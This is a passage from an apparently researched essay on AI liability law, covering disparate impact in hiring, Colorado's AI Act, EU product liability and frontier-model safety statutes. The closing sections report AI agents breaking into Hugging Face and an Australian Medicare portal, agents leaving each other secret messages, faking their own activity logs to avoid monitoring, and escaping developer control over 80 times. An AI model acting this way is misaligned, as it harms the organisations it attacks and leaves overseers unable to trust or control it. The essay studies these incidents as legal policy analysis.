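Courts have not adopted that view, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The EEOC accepts in its new enforcement plan that disparate impact is part of Title VII, according to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* points out that individuals and state agencies can still sue. But they may have fewer records and less federal guidance to rely on. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers to file workforce reports, the kind of record that Beeler ordered Workday to disclose. It also sent the White House a plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines for review, according to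 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The target date for that change to take effect is January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Judges could still use the four-fifths calculation, because the arithmetic does not depend on the guidelines.

Seyfarth Shaw sees the withdrawal as an opening for private lawsuits over hiring software. *Mobley* shows how hard such a suit can be for private lawyers. After almost four years, the plaintiffs have no published figure for a disparity by age, and in January 2026 Lin said the evidence suggested that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The EEOC, by contrast, can demand records from an employer while investigating a complaint, before anyone files a lawsuit.

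### New York City's bias audits

The bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, could in principle supply the missing figures. Employers there may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

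The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is calculated as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, so the law imposes a procedural duty. It omits age and disability, so an audit would not have measured the tool's effect on Mobley's age group.

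The method can also hide a disparity. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few candidates, among whom the disparity may be larger.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share scoring above the median | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Share scoring in the top 5% of all applicants | 6.3% | 3.7% | About 0.6 |

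The published ratio would pass the four-fifths rule even though the ratio among people who get interviews would fail it badly, so an accurate audit could still mislead a job applicant.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law, because under the city's rules a tool counts only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, for example if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Each employer judges this for itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing decided its tool fell outside the law or ignored the law. Employers have a reason to decide that their tools fall outside the law, because publishing a poor ratio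 would give useful evidence to someone bringing a disparate-impact claim.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives a maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day. But the city has relied mostly on complaints, and candidates rarely know that a tool has scored them. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received two complaints in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline about the law, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

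Better enforcement would address the missing audits but not the missing standard. Its main benefit would be evidence, since employers cannot keep a summary confidential once the law requires them to publish it. Beeler protected Workday's tests from disclosure partly because the company had never given the data to a regulator.

### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado's Act, signed in May 2024, imposed a duty that mixed procedure and outcome. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the companies using those systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful disparate impact. High-risk systems were those that make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

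"Reasonable care" is vague, so the legislature offered companies a way to show it. A company that used such a system had to keep a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and after substantial changes, notify the people affected, and give anyone it turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal. If it did these things, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care.

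If Colorado's attorney general had sued an employer over the interview software in the earlier example, with its ratio of 0.73, the judge would have presumed reasonable care once the employer produced its programme, yearly assessments and notices. The attorney general could have rebutted that presumption with evidence. The best evidence might have been the employer's own assessment, if it recorded the gap and the employer changed nothing. An employer that had never calculated the ratio might have been harder to hold liable, unless the attorney general could show that its assessment was too poor to count as compliance.

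The presumption would probably have made less difference at trial than it appears. Under Colorado's ordinary rules of evidence, a presumption makes the other side bring some evidence but does not change who must ultimately prove the case, and the attorney general already had to prove a lack of care. Companies would have benefited earlier, when they were deciding what to spend on compliance and the state was deciding whom to sue. A safe harbour, which protects a company completely once it has followed the steps, would have given companies more certainty but less reason to act on bad results. Some European presumptions help claimants instead.

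Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. He could demand to see impact assessments, which would have avoided some of the obstacles in *Mobley*. Rejected applicants could not sue under the Act, but they could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, where the presumption did not apply.

### Repeal before the first case

No court applied the presumption. Businesses complained about the Act's breadth, cost and uncertainty, and the legislature moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News that he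 had perhaps been ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and requires transparency, documentation and certain rights for affected people. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. The attorney general remains the only enforcer, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado has replaced a mixed duty with process duties, and fewer of them than the old Act had. Without the assessments, a company has less reason to measure whether its software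 disadvantages a group, and the state will find less in the company's files.

The new law leaves more to ordinary discrimination law, and in one respect makes that law more effective. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the new law cancels contract terms under which one company agrees to cover the cost of another's discrimination through these tools. Neither a supplier in Workday's position nor an employer could pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Connecticut has also strengthened the outcome standard. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 employers there cannot use their reliance on AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. To win such a claim, an applicant would still have to show the discrimination.

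## The European Union: risk management in the AI Act and liability for defective software

The European Union (EU) has adopted both procedural duties and outcome standards for AI, in separate laws. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires companies to manage the risks of certain systems, much as Colorado's repealed Act would have done, and authorities enforce it with fines. The Product Liability Directive makes companies compensate people injured by defective software, even if the companies were careful. Member states must apply the Directive from 9 December 2026, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties until December 2027 or later.

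### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act's main duties cover two kinds of "high-risk" systems. Some do sensitive work, such as choosing job applicants, assessing benefit claims or predicting crimes. Others are safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

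| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system, throughout its life |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Provider | Achieve an "appropriate level" of both, and state the level of accuracy in the instructions |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Before first use, record whom the system may harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong |
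| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, following a written plan |

Articles 27 and 72 impose procedural duties. A welfare agency could record in its assessment that a system will probably flag too many foreign nationals, report this to the authority as Article 27 requires, and still use the system without breaching that article.

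Articles 9 and 15 look more like outcome standards, because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and Article 15 requires accuracy, but neither contains a figure. Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* describes Article 9 as the Act's key provision on managing risk. The article requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (as reprinted by DATUREX). The provider defines these metrics and thresholds, which need only be appropriate to the system's purpose.

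Whether a system passes can depend on the measure its provider chooses. The invented benefit program described at the start wrongly flagged 10% of disabled claimants whose claims were in order and 2.5% of the others. If its provider had set a limit of 5% for all honest claimants together, the program would have passed with an overall rate of 4%. An authority could object that this measure was inappropriate, and Article 10 separately requires providers to examine their data for bias, but the Act doesn't set a maximum gap in error rates between groups.

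European standards organisations are writing technical standards that are meant to fill in the detail. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council of June 13 2024*, a scholarly introduction, explains that a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. For most sensitive uses, the provider itself also carries out the required pre-sale check. In practice, it can therefore show that it meets Articles 9 and 15 mainly with test reports and documents that follow a standard. This gives companies some certainty, but it leaves technical committees to decide partly political questions, such as how many wrongful flags are acceptable.

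Article 82 is closer to an outcome standard. If an authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove the danger. The authority can act only if it notices the problem, and affected people cannot use this power themselves.

### Enforcement and the new dates

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, enforce most of these duties. They can demand documents. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An affected person can complain to an authority, but the Act gives no right to compensation.

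The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment gave the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms. The office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

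| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty on staff training |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring, welfare and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
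| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay happened mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Duties as general as "appropriate" accuracy are hard to comply with until someone specifies what they require in practice.

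Older systems get a longer exemption. If a company sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether retraining a model, as DWP does with its fraud model, would count as a significant change. The rule gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them.

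The amendments also openly weakened one duty. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level of it.

Another change could make bias easier to find. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, subject to strict safeguards. A welfare agency in the EU would therefore find it harder to argue that privacy law prevents it from testing for bias, though the amendment does not require it to test.

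### Strict liability for defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985, imposes strict liability, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. She must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

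The new Directive makes clear that software is a product, including an AI system used over the internet. The maker of the software is liable, and so is a company that sells it under its own brand. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for its defects.

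Liability for defective software is an outcome standard because the court examines the safety of the product rather than the care the company took. A company that followed every step in the AI Act can still be liable. Following the law excuses it only if the legal requirement itself made the product defective.

Under an important exception to this standard, a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states may remove this defence for certain products.

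### Evidence that the claimant cannot see

The Directive deals with opaque systems in two ways, the first of which is disclosure. Once a claimant has shown enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to hand over relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the company to present it in an easily understood form. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing.

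According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the evidence may also include new documents that the company has to compile from its records, and courts should protect legally privileged material. A company whose lawyers direct its safety tests, as Workday's did with its bias tests, might therefore be able to keep the results secret in Europe too.

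The second is a set of presumptions, which the company can rebut with evidence.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose the evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
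| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Colorado's presumption would have helped defendants that had kept the right records, whereas the first two presumptions in this table work against a company that failed to disclose evidence or broke a safety rule. According to the recitals, a company breaks such a rule if it does not equip a product to record its own operation where the law requires this. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep such records, so a breach of one of its process duties could help an injured person win compensation. The EU has delayed those duties, so claimants will have to rely on older safety rules for now.

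The last presumption matters most for machine learning. In many countries a claimant must normally prove her case to a high degree of probability. When the technology makes that excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or which of its features make her case hard to prove. According to the recitals, this avoids reversing the burden of proof, because she still has to show something before the company must answer.

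### Products that change after sale

The 1985 law let a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence would have excused many faults that software updates introduce. Under the new Directive, a company cannot use it if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company has control as long as it can supply updates, even if it has stopped doing so.

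Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A company that designs a system capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The Directive does not require companies to provide updates, so a company may stop supporting old software and pay for any injuries that result.

If a product changes enough, including through continuous learning, the law treats it as new and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. Minor updates do not restart the limit.

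A company cannot defeat an injured person's claim by replacing the software, because the claim is for harm the earlier version already caused. A public body facing judicial review can sometimes end the case this way.

### A claim, step by step

Suppose that a Californian company sells an app in the EU that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. The company launches it in March 2027 and retrains the model behind it in an update in April 2028. That June a teacher in Lisbon follows its advice to inject nine units, when she usually needs about six. Her blood sugar falls too low and she passes out. She spends two nights in hospital, pays €800 in medical costs and loses €1,200 in wages. (All the details and figures are invented.)

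1. She chooses whom to sue. The company is liable as the manufacturer, but she may find it easier to sue its authorised representative in the EU.
2. She shows damage. Her injury counts, and so do the medical costs and lost wages that result from it. Whether she can also claim for pain depends on Portuguese law.
3. She asks for evidence. Her hospital records and the dose in the app's history probably make the claim plausible, so the judge orders the company to disclose its tests of the update and a count of similar incidents. If the company refuses, the judge presumes that the app was defective.
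4. She argues that the app was defective. The count shows that 10 of the 40,000 users went to hospital with low blood sugar in the three months before the update, and 30 in the three months after it. If the update had made no difference, chance would produce such a lopsided split about one time in 900. A recommendation of 90 units would have been an obvious malfunction, but nine is not. Her expert cannot explain why the model chose nine, so she asks the judge to accept that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely.
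5. She argues that the defect caused her injury. About 10 of the 30 later cases would probably have happened anyway, so on these figures alone the chance that the update caused hers is about two in three. That might not meet a demanding standard of proof. But once the judge accepts that the app was defective, the second step is easier, because low blood sugar is the typical result of recommending too much insulin. The judge therefore presumes the link.
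6. The company responds. It cannot argue that the defect arose after sale, because it controlled the update. Its terms of use cannot exclude liability. It can point out that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and the earlier version might count as a better one. She would have to persuade the judge that the updated app was unsafe in its own right. The company could also show that she had skipped a meal, or had negligently ignored a later update that fixed the problem.

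If she wins, the company pays her compensation. The judgment does not withdraw the update, and the other 29 people must bring their own claims or join a collective one. If all 30 won with the help of the presumptions, the company would pay for about ten injuries that its update did not cause. Without the presumptions, all 30 might lose, including the 20 or so whom the update did injure. The Directive allows some mistaken payments so that fewer people injured by defective software go uncompensated. The company can avoid these payments by producing evidence, which it is better placed to do than the claimants.

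### Harms that the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can do so for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, she can claim what she pays to restore them, but a shop that loses its accounts this way must rely on its contract or other national law. The old law made claimants bear the first €500 of property damage, a deduction that the new law removes (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

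The Directive excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or damage of these kinds. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) therefore warns companies selling AI agents under their own brand that they will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The recitals also exclude discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they lead to harm that the Directive covers. Even if the Directive had applied to them, it would not have helped the job applicants suing Workday, the claimants Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged or most people who received a Robodebt demand.

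People who suffer discrimination must rely on equality law, which has a presumption of its own. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, women at a Danish company earned less on average than men, and nobody could tell how the employer had calculated individual pay. The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and a woman shows such a gap across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to an opaque AI hiring tool. But a claimant would still need the figures for each group, and the Directive's disclosure rules would not help her get them.

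Information is not a product either. In 2021 the same court held that printing bad medical advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The advice had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The maker of the insulin app could argue that the app's output is also just information, though the calculation seems to be part of how the software works. The argument would be stronger for a general chatbot that repeats bad advice, but courts have yet to decide which software outputs count as information.

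Products that companies put on the market before 9 December 2026 remain under the old law. Claimants have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The ten-year limit becomes 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

The new rules may also start late in some countries. On 4 December 2026, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so until Austria changes its law, a person injured there may be unable to use the new presumptions against a software company.

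### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to address harms that product liability does not cover. It would have applied to claims under national law that require proof of fault, including claims by businesses. It would have covered any damage that national law compensates, including damage from discrimination.

Claimants would still have had to prove fault, such as a breach of certain duties in the AI Act, but the proposal would have made it easier to link that fault to what the AI system did. For example, if a hiring company had failed to check its training data for bias and its software had rejected an applicant, a court could have presumed that the failure led to the rejection, as long as this was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and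 presumed a breach if they refused.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the proposal but withdrew it because national governments were reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, which already cover some aspects of liability.

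Socialist and Green members want new liability rules. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the AI Act, argues that its fines punish companies without compensating victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove when a system acts autonomously. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Her argument would be stronger if the Act's high-risk duties were in force, though even then they would not compensate anybody.

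The dispute does not strictly follow party lines, since the German conservative Axel Voss also wants liability requirements. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risks, describes Voss as very critical of how the Commission enforces the AI Act.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everybody expects the manufacturer to pay. From 9 December, an AI product that injures somebody will fall under the same law as a charger, the Product Liability Directive, which weakens her complaint. Her call for a law that also covers testing and development still points to a gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company. If the agents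 were still in testing, OpenAI could also argue that it had not yet put the product on the market.

Reviving the withdrawn 2022 proposal would only partly fill this gap. Hugging Face could have used it, but would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. A claimant who cannot prove fault needs strict liability for a wider range of harms, which the proposal did not offer.

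## Safety laws for the most capable AI models

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the companies that build the most powerful AI models to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The laws that California and New York have adopted since mostly require developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it.

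### From reasonable care to a published framework

California's *SB 1047*, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable" such harm. According to Inside Global Tech, developers would also have had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards. They would have needed a yearly outside audit and a way to shut the model down.

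Reasonable care is a mixed duty, and Colorado adopted a similar one for discrimination the same year. Brookings argued that requiring reasonable care added little, because American negligence law already expects it of AI developers. A late amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic also stopped the attorney general from suing a careless developer until critical harm was imminent or had happened.

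Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. According to a California Assembly analysis, he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their advice. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

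The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it manages models that only its own staff use, but the company decides what to write about each. These companies must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report certain incidents to the state.

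Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### New York's ban and the European code

New York made a similar change within a few months. As first signed in December 2025, its RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer that had done every test and kept every record could still have broken this rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act only after legislators agreed to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amendment, which Hochul signed in March 2026, removed the ban and the yearly outside audit (Cooley, *New York’s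 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended Act largely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds an office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies another way. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree to go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

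So far this resembles SB 53, but the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can also evaluate the model itself, demand more safeguards and ultimately order the company to withdraw it. California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53.

| | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take "reasonable care"; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat | California's attorney general |
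| SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Do not release a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | New York's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | New York's attorney general |
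| EU code, under the AI Act | Go ahead only if the risk meets the company's own criteria | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |

### Whether a court could judge catastrophic risk

Supporters of process duties say that there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so a judge could not tell an unreasonable risk from a reasonable one. Payslips could show whether a Robodebt demand was correct, and a laboratory could count the errors in police face matching. But the harms these laws are meant to prevent have not happened yet, so they cannot be counted.

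A record without catastrophes would not help much either. If each new model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which almost everybody would consider far too high, ten releases in a row would still pass without one about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%, a regulator would have to see about 300 releases of similar models without a catastrophe. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident without waiting for one by combining the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but there is no comparable method for AI models.

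I think this is a good argument against a numerical limit, but a weaker one against reasonable care.

Judges already decide whether people took enough care against rare accidents. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tugboat owner liable for losing barges in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, although few tugs carried them. The court compared the cheap radios with the harm they could have prevented, and did not need to know the probability of a storm.

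Process duties can also produce the information a later standard would need. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena make this case for incident reports in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They point to the gap between what companies and governments know about AI, and argue that reports on real incidents could settle disagreements about how dangerous it is.

### When the company writes the rule

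SB 53 makes a developer's own promises legally binding. If a developer writes that it will run a test before every release and then skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Critics object that the developer chooses the promises, interprets them and can rewrite them.

The first dispute was about interpretation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026). If companies can settle such ambiguities in their own favour, they have a reason to write vague frameworks.

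In July 2026 the group's founder, Tyler Johnson, said that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached "critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not directly answer when Fortune (2026) asked whether they had. In September the group also accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Outsiders could make these accusations only because the framework was public, which counts in the law's favour, but no court has ruled on any of them.

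Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test of the complaint about rewriting. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

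When a company materially changes its SB 53 framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons together, so it would have met this requirement. The critics are right that the attorney general can penalise a company for giving no justification, or for making a misleading statement, but not for giving a weak justification.

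SB 53 may not have covered the pause commitment. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, and described the scaling policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its most demanding promises out of the document that legally binds it. A prosecutor could argue that the scaling policy also counts as a framework, which the Act defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. No court has considered the question.

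A duty of reasonable care would have been harder to escape, because a company cannot amend a statute. It would not necessarily have forced Anthropic to pause, since a judge might have found its other safeguards sufficient. But *T.J. Hooper* suggests that competitors' failure to take a precaution is a poor defence for not taking it. Anthropic's reasons also support a common standard, because a pause that bound every developer would not have left Anthropic behind. A state law could achieve this only in part, since it is hard to enforce against developers overseas.

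### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with figures on the country's public health insurance, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The Australian government revealed the incident in September. OpenAI took months to disclose it, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also found delays within the Australian government.

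| | Report to | Deadline | Would the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | New York's new oversight office | 72 hours | Not yet in effect, and uses California's definition |
| EU code | The AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if the model is one the AI Act covers and the breach was serious enough |

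SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require harm, and for loss of control that harm must be death or bodily injury. There is no sign that the Medicare breach hurt anyone. The fourth kind occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It is unclear whether the agent deceived OpenAI, and opening files on a statistics website is far less serious than the billion dollars of damage that the law treats as catastrophic.

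California officials took a narrow view of a much more serious case, the Hugging Face attack. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring, so the case for a mandatory report is stronger than it was at the hearing. The state would still have to find a materially increased risk of catastrophe. As Arnold and Llerena point out, such things are difficult to establish before a report exists.

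A spokesperson defended the office, telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is partly reasonable, since many minor reports would be of little use. But the report the law requires is short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. This would be a small burden for an incident in which about 700 agents attacked another company.

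Australia would have learned nothing even from a mandatory report, because reports under SB 53 are confidential. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the Act does not mention foreign governments. Australia's own data breach law requires whoever holds the personal information to report a breach, and in this case that was not OpenAI.

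### Whether any duty forbade the break-in

None of the laws on advanced models directly forbade the agents' conduct. SB 53 would penalise OpenAI only if it had broken its own framework or misled the public. The ban in SB 1047 would probably not have applied either, because it exempted uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model, and OpenAI was running an evaluation when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he may be right about the bill's reporting duty, which extended to some failures of control that increased the risk of critical harm.

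Australia's ordinary criminal law makes it a crime to obtain restricted data without authority, but only if the offender intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. A court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told it to enter the portal.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, using two older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own policies. It also mentions attacks on foreign government databases holding health information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted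 to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had made only 27 of those incidents public.

The choice of laws matters because their remedies differ. In a public nuisance case, a judge can order the defendant to stop interfering with rights that a community shares, while SB 53 provides only monetary remedies. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation by each defendant, so 80 incidents, counted once against each of the two OpenAI companies, would come to $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a business misled, which could make the total far larger.

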